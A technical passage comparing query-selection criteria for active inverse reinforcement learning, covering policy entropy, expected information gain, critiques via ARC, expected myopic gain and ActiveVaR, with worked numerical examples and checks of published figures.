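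The 2025 paper makes a different objection, using an example with two states and two actions in each. In the first, the settled state, one action is worth 5 or 7 and the other 1, as in the earlier example, so the learner already knows which is better. In the second, the open state, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner doesn't know which to choose. With $\beta = 2$, Bajgar and colleagues calculate a policy entropy of 1.0 for the settled state and 0.860 for the open one. A learner that asks where entropy is highest would therefore ask in the settled state, where it has nothing to learn about how to act.

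These scores are in bits, and it is possible to reconstruct them by treating the rewards as Q-values and the two values in the open state as independent. In that state, the two actions are equal with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and each is better by 1 with probability 0.09. The demonstrator's probability of taking the first action is accordingly 0.5, 0.881 or 0.119. The entropy of that three-way split is

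$$-0.82\log_2 0.82 - 2 \times 0.09\log_2 0.09 = 0.860.$$

In the settled state, the probability of the better action is either 0.99966 or 0.999994. These two values are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, which matches the published score.

But this calculation treats 0.99966 and 0.999994 as different outcomes. The 2009 rule sorts probabilities into bins, and with $K = 10$ both fall between 0.9 and 1. The probabilities of the worse action also share the lowest bin, so the settled state scores 0. The three values in the open state fall in separate bins, so that state still scores 0.860, and the learner correctly asks there. Separating the two probabilities in the settled state would take nearly 3,000 bins. Lopes and colleagues leave $K$ open in their definition, but Bajgar and colleagues used ten bins in their own experiments with the method. Their example therefore counts against an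 unbinned version of policy entropy, not against the rule they tested.

The general criticism still holds with different numbers. Suppose the better action in the settled state is ahead by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The demonstrator then takes it with probability 0.731 or 0.953. These probabilities fall in different bins, so the settled state scores 1 bit even with $K = 10$, and the learner asks there although it already knows what to do. The next table compares the cases, with all entropies in nats and $\beta = 2$ throughout.

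| State | Policy entropy, no bins | Policy entropy, ten bins | Information from one answer | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled, ahead by 4 or 6 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Settled, ahead by 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Open | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| Original fork | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.328 | 0.5 |

Without bins, the original fork and both settled states have the same policy entropy, but one answer at the fork gives over six times as much information as one in the more informative settled state. Policy entropy measures how much the learner would find out if the demonstrator could reveal the exact action probabilities. But the demonstrator provides only one action drawn from them, which barely helps to distinguish a probability of 0.99966 from one of 0.999994. The unbinned score is therefore an upper limit on the information in an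 answer, and often a very loose one.

Bins help when they merge nearly equal probabilities, but they can also separate them. Suppose the learner knows that two actions differ in value by 0.01 but not which is better. The demonstrator then chooses the first with probability 0.505 or 0.495. Ten bins have an edge at 0.5, so these two probabilities land in different bins and the state gets the same score as the fork. Yet choosing the worse action loses only 0.01 in value, and the learner would need thousands of answers to find out which action is better. With eleven bins, both probabilities fall in the middle bin and the score is zero.

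Near-ties among five actions cause similar trouble when $K = 10$, because each probability is close to 0.2, which is another bin edge. This could have affected the 8×8 experiment, where the demonstrator had five actions and Bajgar and colleagues used ten bins. Policy entropy left the learner with more regret and more uncertainty about the reward than either of their information criteria did, but they don't report a run with a different number of bins, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to binning.

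## Expected information gain about the reward

Expected information gain is the information term in the split of predictive action entropy. A learner that selects questions by this score asks the one from which it expects to learn the most about the reward. Unlike policy entropy, the score needs no bins and counts only what a single answer can reveal.

The idea comes from statistics. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (Huan and Marzouk, 2011) traces it to Dennis Lindley, who suggested choosing experiments by how much information they are expected to provide about unknown parameters. Bajgar and colleagues used it in 2024 to choose where a demonstration should start, and in 2025 they named this version Reward-EIG.

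### Two ways to compute the same number

The first form is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward posterior. For a query that asks for one action in state $s$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s) = H(r \mid D) - \sum_a P(a \mid s, D)\, H\big(r \mid D, (s,a)\big).$$

The learner imagines each possible answer, works out what it would then believe, and weights the resulting entropies by how probable the answers are. The second form leaves out the updated beliefs and compares two forecasts of the action, one made with the reward known and one without:

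$$\mathrm{EIG}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\left[\sum_a P(a \mid s, r)\,\ln\frac{P(a \mid s, r)}{P(a \mid s, D)}\right].$$

Bayes' rule connects them. An answer $a$ multiplies the probability of each reward by $P(a \mid s,r)/P(a \mid s,D)$, so

$$\ln\frac{p(r \mid D,(s,a))}{p(r \mid D)} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid s,r)}{P(a \mid s,D)}.$$

Averaging the left side over rewards and answers gives the expected fall in entropy, and averaging the right side gives the expected log-ratio. Both equal the mutual information between the answer and the reward. The ratio of two action probabilities doesn't depend on the reward's units, so the expected log-ratio works for continuous rewards too.

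The first query at the fork, with $\beta = 2$, is easy to check in the second form. The log-ratios are $\ln(0.881/0.5) = 0.566$ and $\ln(0.119/0.5) = -1.434$, and their average is

$$0.881 \times 0.566 - 0.119 \times 1.434 = 0.328 \text{ nats}.$$

This matches the fall in entropy calculated earlier.

Suppose the first answer was "left". The second query is more interesting because its two possible answers have very different effects.

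| Second answer | Probability | Fall in entropy | Divergence of the new belief from the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.790 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| right | 0.210 | −0.328 | 0.434 |
| Weighted average | | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The answer "right" would leave the learner less certain, because it would bring the belief back from 0.881 to 0.5. Entropy can therefore rise after a single answer, although it cannot rise on average. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_r p_{\text{new}}(r)\ln\big(p_{\text{new}}(r)/p_{\text{old}}(r)\big)$, which measures how far an answer moves the belief in any direction. By this measure, the surprising answer is more informative. The two columns give different values for each answer but have the same average, so a learner can use either to score the query.

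### Estimating the score from samples

With $N$ sampled rewards and their Q-values, the learner can score a single-action query without simulating anything. It computes $P(a \mid s, r_i)$ for every action and every sample, averages over the samples to get the forecast, and puts both into the second form. With 20 samples and five actions, this means computing 100 probabilities per state. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derives an improved estimator of this kind for experiments with discrete outcomes.

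Listing the answers becomes impossible when the demonstrator provides a trajectory. Fifteen steps with five actions allow about 30 billion action sequences. In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues therefore sample the answers too. For each possible starting state:

1. Draw $N_r$ rewards from the reward posterior, with their Q-values.
2. For each reward $r_i$, simulate $N_\tau$ trajectories by a Boltzmann demonstrator who has that reward.
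3. For each simulated trajectory $\tau$, multiply the action probabilities along it to get $p(\tau \mid r_i)$.
4. Compute the same product under every other sampled reward and average all $N_r$ of them, which gives an estimate of $p(\tau \mid D)$.
5. Average $\ln p(\tau \mid r_i) - \ln p(\tau \mid D)$ over all the simulated trajectories.

The transition probabilities cancel here too, so the learner can leave them out of steps 3 and 4. In the jail, all the log-ratios are zero and the estimate is exact, however few samples there are.

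Statisticians call this a nested Monte Carlo estimator, because each term of the outer average contains an inner average. *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain* (2025) notes that the number of probabilities to compute is the product of the two sample sizes. Bajgar and colleagues used 20 rewards and two trajectories per reward, so each starting state required 40 simulated trajectories and 800 trajectory probabilities.

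The estimate is biased when samples are few because the logarithm is a curved function, so taking the logarithm of the inner average introduces bias even though the average itself is unbiased. Huan and Marzouk report that when the inner samples are separate from the outer ones, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of inner samples, while the variance depends mainly on the number of outer samples. According to *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018), the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ outer samples and $1/\varepsilon$ inner ones to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

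Sharing one list of rewards between the two averages, as Bajgar and colleagues do, makes the estimate too low on average rather than too high. The first query at the fork has an expected information gain of 0.328 nats. With a single separate sample in the inner average, the estimate would be 0.762 on average. If the learner reuses the one reward that generated the answer, the two probabilities are identical and the estimate is always zero. With 20 samples, the average estimates are 0.343 for separate lists and 0.313 for a shared one, so the bias is small in this example. Huan and Marzouk also share samples, partly because sharing prevents a near-zero inner average from producing an enormous score.

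Sharing also limits how high the estimate can go, which matters for long trajectories. The inner average always includes the reward that generated the trajectory, so it is at least $1/N_r$ of the probability that reward gives the trajectory, and no log-ratio can exceed $\ln N_r$. With 20 rewards, the highest possible score is 3.0 nats. Suppose 1,000 rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory from one start would identify the right one while a trajectory from another would only narrow them down to ten. The true values are 6.9 and 4.6 nats, but both estimates would be close to 3.0, so sampling noise could determine which start is chosen.

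The size of the bias depends on the query, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out, so it can change which query ranks first. A bias that was the same for every query wouldn't matter, since the learner only needs the ranking.

A learner can save computation by estimating some scores less precisely than others. Bajgar and colleagues simulate a few trajectories from each start and treat each log-ratio as a noisy measurement of that start's true score. They then repeatedly add simulations at the start with the highest plausible score, defined as the current estimate plus three times its standard deviation. Simulating every start equally often took about twice as many simulations to match the results.

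Sampling the rewards took around 20 seconds per round, and scoring took between six and seven. In experimental design more generally, each probability may require running a slow physical model. Ryan, who proposed a widely used nested estimator in 2003, concluded that a full search over possible experiments was infeasible for his model of material fatigue. An IRL learner avoids most of that computation because it already has the Q-values from sampling the rewards.

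### Whole trajectories

For a demonstration that starts in $s_0$, Reward-EIG is the mutual information between the whole trajectory and the reward, $I(\tau; r \mid s_0, D)$. The chain rule of information splits it into one term per action:

$$I(\tau; r \mid s_0, D) = \sum_t I(a_t; r \mid h_t, D),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the learner has seen on the way, up to and including state $s_t$. Each term measures what an action adds to the actions before it. The moves from state to state add nothing of their own.

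On the earlier route with two junctions and one preference, the expected information gain is 0.328 nats from the first answer and 0.149 from the second, once the learner has updated on the first, for a total of 0.477. Scoring each junction separately with the learner's present belief and adding the scores would give 0.656. This sum is 0.179 nats too high because it counts the information shared by both answers twice.

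Huan and Marzouk prove in general that two experiments fixed in advance never provide more information together than the sum of what each would provide alone, as long as their results are independent once the parameters are known. The same reasoning applies to a learner that must send several questions at once. The original fork has a slightly higher score than the high-stakes fork, 0.328 nats against 0.325. But if the preferences at the two forks are unrelated, asking once at each provides 0.653 nats, while asking twice at the original fork provides 0.477.

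Adding up separate scores can also underestimate the total when the route depends on the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the learner is 98.2% sure that left is better, and the demonstrator reaches a second junction only by going right at the first. The same preference and the same difference in Q-values apply at both. Under the learner's current belief, a question at either junction has an expected information gain of 0.027 nats. But if the demonstrator goes right and reaches the second junction, the learner's confidence drops to 88.1%, and the expected gain from the next answer rises to 0.149 nats. The whole trajectory therefore has an expected gain of 0.046 nats, while the sum of separate scores, with the second weighted by the 13% chance of getting there, is only 0.030. An estimator that compares probabilities of whole trajectories gives the correct total in both cases.

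No term in the chain rule can be negative, and the first is the score of asking for a single action in $s_0$, so a trajectory is worth at least as much as its first action. Bajgar and colleagues extend this to any single state the trajectory visits, but it's guaranteed only for states the demonstrator is certain to visit. If a trajectory reaches the fork by chance only one time in ten, and nothing else in it is informative, it's worth 0.033 nats, a tenth of what the learner would get by asking at the fork.

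Whether to ask for trajectories depends on how much effort they take from the demonstrator. In the 2024 experiments, where demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, the learner gained much more information from a trajectory than from a single action, but more still from eight single actions in states it chose. On the map with the jail, the advantage of trajectories over single actions mostly disappeared. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that nearly all the information there came from a few squares, so one well-chosen action was almost as good as a whole trajectory.

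In all these methods, the learner is greedy: it picks the best next question without planning later ones. Huan and Marzouk note that this isn't necessarily optimal over many experiments, and that planning the whole sequence would be better.

### Asking for a critique

Some people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it, perhaps because they don't know how the robot moves or aren't in the same room. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot proposes a trajectory, and the person marks where the behaviour turns from good to bad or back and labels each segment. Their algorithm, ARC, treats every action in a good segment as optimal and every action in a bad one as suboptimal.

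The learner needs a probability for these labels under each candidate reward. Cui and Niekum reuse the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,r) = P(a \mid s,r), \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s,a,r) = 1 - P(a \mid s,r).$$

The likelihood of a critique is the product of these probabilities over the labelled actions. At the fork, the label "going left is bad" has the same probability as a demonstrator going right, so a label there is as informative as a demonstration.

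A label provides less information when there are more actions to choose from. If exactly one of four actions is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the answers are free of noise, a demonstration provides $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats and a label on one action provides 0.562. But labels take little effort. In the 8×8 gridworlds that Cui and Niekum simulated, labeling all eight actions in a trajectory required two segmentation points on average.

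The formula fits less well when actions are tied. Suppose three of four actions are equally good and the fourth is far worse. A person who follows the instructions marks all three as good, but the model gives each of them only a one-in-three chance of that label. A "good" label therefore counts as three times more likely under a reward that makes the action the only good one than under a reward that ties it with two others, although the person would give the same label under both.

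ARC chooses the trajectory as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and compute an optimal policy for some of them.
2. Follow each of these policies for a fixed number of steps to get a set of candidate trajectories.
3. For each action in a candidate, compute the divergence between the present belief and the belief after a "good" label, and do the same for "bad". Weight the two divergences by how probable the labels are and add them.
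4. Assume that the action gets its expected label, add this label to the data, and move on to the next action.
5. Add up the gains along the trajectory, with a weight of $0.9^i$ on the gain from action $i$.
6. Show the person the candidate with the highest total.

The weights in step 3 matter because an improbable label would change the belief a lot but will rarely occur. The weighted sum is the expected information gain of one label, by the same identity as in the table for the second query at the fork.

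Step 2 limits the search because four actions over eight time steps give 65,536 action sequences from each start. Building a trajectory greedily, one informative action at a time, would be faster, but the robot might move back and forth between two states, which a person would find hard to judge. A trajectory that is optimal for one sampled reward at least has a consistent purpose.

Step 4 follows the chain rule by taking earlier labels into account in each gain, but it considers only one possible sequence of those labels. Suppose the learner has seen one "left" at the fork and considers a trajectory that goes left there twice more. The first label has an expected gain of 0.149 nats. If that label turns out as expected, the second has an expected gain of only 0.027 nats, which is the figure ARC would use. But there is a 21% chance that the first label is "bad", in which case the second would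 have an expected gain of 0.328 nats. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.090 nats, over three times ARC's figure. Cui and Niekum apply the falling weights because later estimates depend on more assumptions, but here the weights would make the underestimate worse.

The published figures also suggest that ARC's scores don't measure information accurately. In a 5×5 gridworld illustration, the estimated gain from labelling one action is between 4.3 and 5.3 in each of four rounds, but a choice between two labels can't provide more than $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, or one bit, on average. One possible cause is that the pseudocode never normalises the label probabilities it uses as weights. The scores may still rank queries usefully. In a simulated task of placing an object next to two others, ARC's second and third queries were mostly near the high-reward places.

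ARC also takes far more computation than the estimator for demonstrations. It uses the first form of the criterion, so it samples the posterior again for each possible label on each action, and every sampling step requires solving a decision process. The log-ratio form needs only one list of rewards for all the queries.

### Reward details that no decision depends on

Brown and colleagues object that ARC is "purely exploratory" because it accounts for information about the reward but not for how well the learned policy performs. The same objection applies to Reward-EIG. Its formula includes neither the apprentice policy nor the distribution of starting states, so a detail of the reward counts equally whether or not the apprentice will need it.

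Suppose that, on a map like the one with the jail, each ordinary step has a penalty of 1 and the learner knows that the penalty for a lava square is either 50 or 90, with equal probability. The apprentice can always walk around the lava in five extra steps from where it starts, so its best route is the same under either penalty. In a corner where the apprentice never starts, the way around takes 60 extra steps. Ignoring discounting, a demonstrator there would cross the lava if the penalty is 50 and walk around it if the penalty is 90. A demonstration from that corner provides about 0.693 nats of information, the most that any query about two equally likely rewards can provide, but it doesn't help the apprentice.

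Reward-EIG can rank such a query above one that would reduce regret. In the settled state, where the better action is ahead by either 0.5 or 1.5, an answer provides 0.050 nats but can't improve the apprentice's choice. At a high-stakes fork, where the wrong turn loses 10 and the apprentice is already 99.5% sure of the right one, the expected regret is 0.05. One answer there would remove nearly all of that regret but provides only 0.031 nats, so reward-EIG ranks the settled state first.

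Cui and Niekum's 5×5 illustration shows the same mismatch in a single run. Between the first and second rounds, the entropy of the reward posterior fell from 232 to 160, while the loss of the learned policy fell only from 32% to 28%. In the last round the entropy fell only slightly, from 151.7 to 150.4, but the loss fell from 24% to zero.

The demonstrator's behaviour limits how many questions the learner wastes. A fairly reliable demonstrator reveals hardly anything about the exact size of a large advantage, as in the earlier state where one action was worth 5 or 7 and the other 1, so the learner is unlikely to ask many questions about it. The learner is more likely to waste questions on states where the advantage is small enough that the demonstrator often makes mistakes, and on parts of the map that the apprentice won't visit.

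The extra detail is useful when the goal is to learn the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of finding out what drivers care about. For a goal like that, the penalty for lava is part of the answer. A learner that only needs a good policy on one map can use the same mathematics, with the apprentice's regret as the unknown instead of the reward.

The detail also helps when the apprentice will later work somewhere else. If someone closes the short way around the lava and leaves only the 60-step one, an apprentice that knows the penalty for lava will make the right choice, and one that doesn't may lose 10 or 30. For this purpose, Villin and colleagues use a related measure of information that compares how strongly the reward's details affect optimal behaviour in each environment with how much the learner already knows about those details. They prove that, after enough initial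 demonstrations, the apprentice's loss in any of the available environments is with high probability at most this score times a factor that is the same for all of them. The apprentice might lose most in the environment with the highest score, so the learner should ask there next.

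## Criteria based on value and risk: asking where a wrong guess would cost most

Information about the reward helps an apprentice only if it leads to better actions. Expected myopic gain scores a question by how much return the apprentice is expected to gain from the answer. With ActiveVaR, the apprentice asks wherever its current policy might lose the most, without considering the possible answers.

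### Expected myopic gain

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, had in mind a robot whose operator can't supervise it all the time. Their robot asked about a reward or a transition probability, and the operator stated it outright. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, extended the method to questions about which action the operator would take, which reveal the reward only indirectly. The learner scores a question about state $s$ as follows:

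1. Forecast the probability of each possible answer $a$.
2. Work out the reward posterior that would follow from that answer.
3. Find the best policy for the updated posterior.
4. Under the updated posterior, subtract the expected return of the present policy from that of the new one.
5. Average these gains over the answers, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{EMG}(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s, D)\,\Big[V^{\pi_a}_{\bar r_a}(s_c) - V^{\pi}_{\bar r_a}(s_c)\Big],$$

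where $s_c$ is the apprentice's current state, $\pi$ its present policy, $\bar r_a$ the mean reward after answer $a$, and $\pi_a$ the best policy for that mean reward. If the apprentice hasn't started yet, the learner averages over the possible starting states.

At the fork with $\beta = 2$, suppose the apprentice goes left by default. The answer "left" doesn't change its choice. The answer "right" makes the learner 88.1% sure that right is better, so switching gains $0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.381. This equals the fall in expected regret from 0.5 to 0.119, and the two are always equal when the apprentice plans for the mean reward. On average, the answer doesn't change how much an optimal policy would earn, so any expected gain for the apprentice lowers its expected regret by the same amount.

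Step 4 evaluates both policies under the updated posterior. Suppose an operator reveals that a reward is 5 when the learner expected 6, and the apprentice's policy stays the same. Comparing the new expected return with the old one would give a loss of 1, even though the learner has only gained information. Evaluating both policies under the updated posterior gives a gain of zero. The two calculations have the same average over all possible answers, so they rank questions identically and differ only in the values they give for individual answers.

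Using the mean reward saves a lot of computation because the learner needs to plan only once per answer, but averaging the reward's parameters can give the wrong reward function. Suppose a puddle is equally likely to be at either end of a room. Averaging the two positions puts the puddle in the middle, where there is certainly none, while averaging the two reward functions puts half the penalty at each end. Cohn and colleagues therefore average the parameters only when the reward is linear in them, and otherwise average the reward functions.

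A question has no expected gain if none of its answers would change what the apprentice does from its current state. This rules out questions about the locked cell and the settled state. It also rules out asking about the corner where a demonstration would reveal the penalty for lava, since the apprentice never starts there. In the puddle world, Cohn and colleagues found that the learner favoured questions about states near the start when the discount factor was low and around the goal when it was very close to 1.

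The same idea is common in research on eliciting people's preferences, where it is called expected value of information. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, say that finding the best question by this measure usually takes too much computation. In the 2011 implementation by Cohn and colleagues, scoring one question by expected myopic gain took about 200 times as long as scoring it by policy entropy. They also tried a hybrid that uses policy entropy to make a shortlist and expected myopic gain to choose from it.

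### What "myopic" gives up

The score ignores any questions the learner might ask later. Cohn and colleagues proved in 2010 that the question with the highest expected gain is optimal if the learner can ask only one and then commits to a policy. If the learner can ask more, the score can be badly wrong, even at the fork.

Suppose the demonstrator has gone left once. If the next answer is "left", the apprentice keeps going left. If it is "right", the belief returns to 50–50, and going left is still as good as going right. Neither answer gives the apprentice a reason to switch, so the expected myopic gain is exactly zero, although the apprentice has a 12% chance of being wrong.

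Asking two more questions would lower the expected regret from 0.119 to 0.039. With probability 0.105 both answers are "right", and switching then gains 0.762, so the pair is worth 0.080. But under the 2010 rule, the learner asks a question only if the expected gain from that question alone exceeds the penalty for asking it. One more question has no expected gain on its own, so the learner would stop after the first answer, however small the penalty. Expected information gain avoids this problem because the next answer is still expected to provide 0.149 nats of information about the reward.

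Planning whole sequences of questions, with each one depending on the answers so far, would address this but is usually impractical because the number of possibilities grows too fast. The puddle world in the 2011 paper has 441 states and four actions, so there are 1,764 possible question-answer pairs, about 3.1 million sequences of two pairs and 5.5 billion of three. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final belief, but merging the duplicates reduces the three-question total by a factor of six at most, and the learner would have to find a policy for each remaining belief. This planning problem is a decision process whose state includes the learner's belief, and Cohn and colleagues call it intractable in all but the simplest cases.

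Choosing one question at a time has an advantage over fixing a list in advance, because the second question can depend on the first answer. In two of four small tests in the 2010 paper, two questions chosen by expected myopic gain were worth more on average than the best fixed pair. The best adaptive plan might have done even better, but the researchers couldn't compute it.

The score also leaves out the option of waiting. A robot that is already moving may soon reach a place where it can ask something more relevant. Cohn and colleagues suggest postponing a question as long as every possible answer would lead to the same next action.

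### ActiveVaR

Brown and colleagues avoid the cost of imagining answers by looking only at what the apprentice might lose now. Their measure comes from finance. The α-value at risk, or α-VaR, of an uncertain loss $Z$ is

$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\},$$

the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least $\alpha$. If a policy's 0.95-VaR is 3, the learner is at least 95% sure that the policy loses no more than 3. One round of ActiveVaR works as follows:

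1. Sample rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ from the reward posterior.
2. Take the most probable reward and compute its optimal policy, $\pi_{\text{MAP}}$. This is the apprentice policy.
3. For every state $s$ and every sample, compute the loss from following the apprentice policy from there on:

$$Z_i(s) = V^*_{r_i}(s) - V^{\pi_{\text{MAP}}}_{r_i}(s).$$

4. Sort the losses for each state and read off the α-quantile, or an upper confidence bound on it.
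5. Ask for the demonstrator's action in the state with the largest value.
6. Add the answer to the data, sample the rewards again and recompute the apprentice policy and its quantiles.
7. Stop if the largest quantile is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Otherwise go back to step 5.

The check comes after the question, so the algorithm as published always asks at least once, even if the initial demonstrations were enough.

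After the demonstrator answers "left" once at the fork, the apprentice goes left and loses 1 with probability 0.119. The 0.95-VaR is therefore 1, so ActiveVaR can still ask about the fork even though the expected myopic gain is zero. After a second "left", the probability of a mistake falls to 0.018 and the 0.95-VaR drops to zero. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the VaR would not reach zero until a third "left".

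The method takes little computation because it needs only one list of samples, and the sampler has already computed the optimal values. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as types of terrain, the learner can calculate once how often the apprentice will meet each feature from each state, with later visits discounted. The return under any sampled reward is then a weighted sum of these discounted counts. In one comparison, a round took about a hundredth of a second, compared with more than 14 minutes for ARC.

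Penalties that no policy can avoid don't count as losses. In an example from Brown and colleagues, every route from the rightmost squares of a small map crosses blue terrain with an unknown penalty. The optimal policy incurs this penalty too, so it cancels in step 3. With ActiveVaR, the learner asked its second question beside a yellow square, while with policy entropy it asked beside the blue terrain again.

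The same scores can select other kinds of query. To get a critique, the robot shows what its policy would do from the riskiest state. In a table-setting task, Brown and colleagues measured the loss as the distance between the robot's placement of an object and the best placement under each sampled reward. The robot then asked for a demonstration in the table layout with the highest 0.95-VaR.

Part of the risk can come from the choice of apprentice policy. In the earlier shortcut example, planning for the most probable reward leaves a 40% chance of losing 10, so the 0.95-VaR is 10. Taking the main road would reduce it to 1, so the learner could remove most of this risk without asking anything. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to find such cautious policies. They start from the policy that best fits the demonstrations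 and repeatedly change the action in one state, each time choosing the change that lowers the 0.99-VaR most. In their example, the resulting policy avoids red squares, which the one demonstration had shown to be worse than white ones by an unknown amount.

### A confidence bound from sorted samples

If a learner estimates the 0.95-VaR as the 95th smallest of 100 sampled losses, the estimate is too low more often than not. Brown and Niekum therefore use a larger loss from the sample, chosen so that it is at least as large as the true VaR with probability $1-\delta$.

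The argument works for any distribution of losses. For simplicity, suppose the distribution is continuous. Each independent sample then falls below the true quantile $\nu_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution. The $j$th smallest loss, $Y_j$, lies above the quantile exactly when at most $j-1$ samples lie below it:

$$P(\nu_\alpha < Y_j) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

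For 100 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, this gives the following probabilities.

| Loss used as the bound | Chance that it exceeds the true 0.95-VaR |
|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 38% |
| 96th | 56% |
| 97th | 74% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |
| 100th (the largest) | 99.4% |

For 95% confidence the learner needs the 99th smallest loss, which is the second largest. Brown and Niekum find the position with a normal approximation,

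$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil = \lceil 95 + 3.58 - 0.5\rceil = 99.$$

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses the exact binomial distribution. Its formula for the position gives 98 here, which is correct if the list is numbered from zero, as in most programming languages. Counting from one would give a bound with only 88% confidence.

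Too few samples can't give a 95% confidence upper bound on the VaR. The 0.95-VaR needs at least 59 samples, because with fewer, even the largest sampled loss has less than a 95% chance of exceeding it. The 0.99-VaR needs at least 299. With only 100 samples, the approximate formula for the 0.99-VaR bound calls for the 101st smallest loss, which doesn't exist.

The 95% in "0.95-VaR" refers to the learner's belief about the reward, which only more demonstrations can improve and which is only as accurate as the assumed model of the demonstrator. The 95% confidence level instead refers to sampling error, which the learner can reduce by computing for longer.

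The binomial calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but a random walk through the space of rewards takes small steps, so neighbouring samples are similar. In an extreme case, the 100 losses might consist of 20 independent values repeated five times each. The 99th smallest loss is the largest of those 20 values, and its chance of exceeding the true quantile is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$, although the learner would report 96%.

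Brown and Niekum reduce the problem by keeping only every 20th sample. They discard the first 100 steps of a 10,000-step walk, so about 495 samples remain, and the bound is the 478th smallest loss. Keeping fewer samples doesn't help if the walk never reaches some of the plausible rewards. The losses under those rewards would be missing from the list, and choosing a different position in the list wouldn't correct for that.

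### Stopping at a percentage

A threshold in raw reward units is hard to choose because doubling every reward doubles every loss. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1, but a user still has no easy way to tell whether a loss of 0.1 is acceptable. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing each loss by the optimal return from the same state:

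$$\frac{V^*_r(s) - V^{\pi_{\text{MAP}}}_r(s)}{V^*_r(s)}.$$

With a threshold of 5%, the learner stops once it is confident that the apprentice earns within 5% of the best possible return.

This percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the optimal return is 10 and the apprentice earns 9, a loss of 10%. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 10 to every return. The best actions stay the same, but the loss is now 1 in 20, or 5%. Subtracting 1 per step from the original rewards makes the optimal return zero, so the ratio is undefined. Subtracting 2 makes the ratio −10%, which is below any positive threshold. Tasks with a penalty for every step can easily have negative returns, so this could happen in practice.

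Trinh and colleagues divide by the gap between the optimal policy and one that picks actions uniformly at random:

$$\frac{V^*_r - V^{\pi}_r}{V^*_r - V^{\text{rand}}_r}.$$

If the random policy earns 5 in the same example, the loss is $1/5 = 20\%$, and it stays at 20% when every return shifts by the same amount. A loss of 0% means the apprentice is optimal, and 100% means it does no better than the random policy.

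Normalising can also change which question the learner asks. Under the appendix's rule, a possible loss of 10 where the optimal return is 100 counts as 10%, while a possible loss of 1 where the optimal return is 5 counts as 20%, so the learner would ask about the loss of 1 first.

The states covered by the stopping rule also affect when the learner stops asking. The pseudocode for ActiveVaR takes the maximum over all states, so a state the apprentice will never visit can keep the learner asking. The accompanying text, however, mentions only starting states. Trinh and colleagues average the policy's regret over the starting states to get a single figure for the whole policy.

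A learner that repeats the check after every answer has more chances to stop too early because of an unrepresentative set of samples. Requiring every state to pass the check doesn't make this more likely, because the learner would still have to underestimate the risk in the worst state.

### A question in the wrong place

The loss in ActiveVaR covers everything the apprentice does from a state onwards, so a state can look risky because of a mistake the apprentice might make later. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second. There, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and the task ends. The learner knows the possible rewards in each state but not which action gives which, and all four combinations are equally likely. Tasks are equally likely to start in either state.

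An apprentice that picks the wrong action in the second state gets −10 instead of +10, a loss of 20. It has an even chance of doing so, so the 0.9-VaR there is 20. Starting from the first state, it has a 1/4 chance of choosing wrongly in both states and losing $4 + 20\gamma$, which is the 0.9-VaR in the first state. ActiveVaR therefore queries the first state when $4 + 20\gamma > 20$, or $\gamma > 0.8$.

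The paper gives the two quantiles as $2 + 10\gamma$ and 10, which are half these values. It treats the apprentice's return as 0, its average over the possible rewards, so the figures are mean losses rather than quantiles. Because both are halved, the switch still happens at $\gamma = 0.8$.

To see what each question achieves, assume that the demonstrator's answer is reliable. The expected regret at the outset, averaged over the two starting states, is

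$$\tfrac12(2 + 10\gamma) + \tfrac12(10) = 6 + 5\gamma.$$

The paper gives $6 + 10\gamma$, which doesn't follow from its terms. An answer in the first state leaves an expected regret of $\tfrac12(10\gamma) + \tfrac12(10) = 5 + 5\gamma$, and an answer in the second leaves $\tfrac12(2) = 1$. The next table shows the results for $\gamma = 0.9$, where the expected regret before any question is 10.5.

| | First state | Second state |
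|---|---|---|
| 0.9-VaR of the total loss from here | 22 | 20 |
| Expected regret after asking here | 9.5 | 1 |
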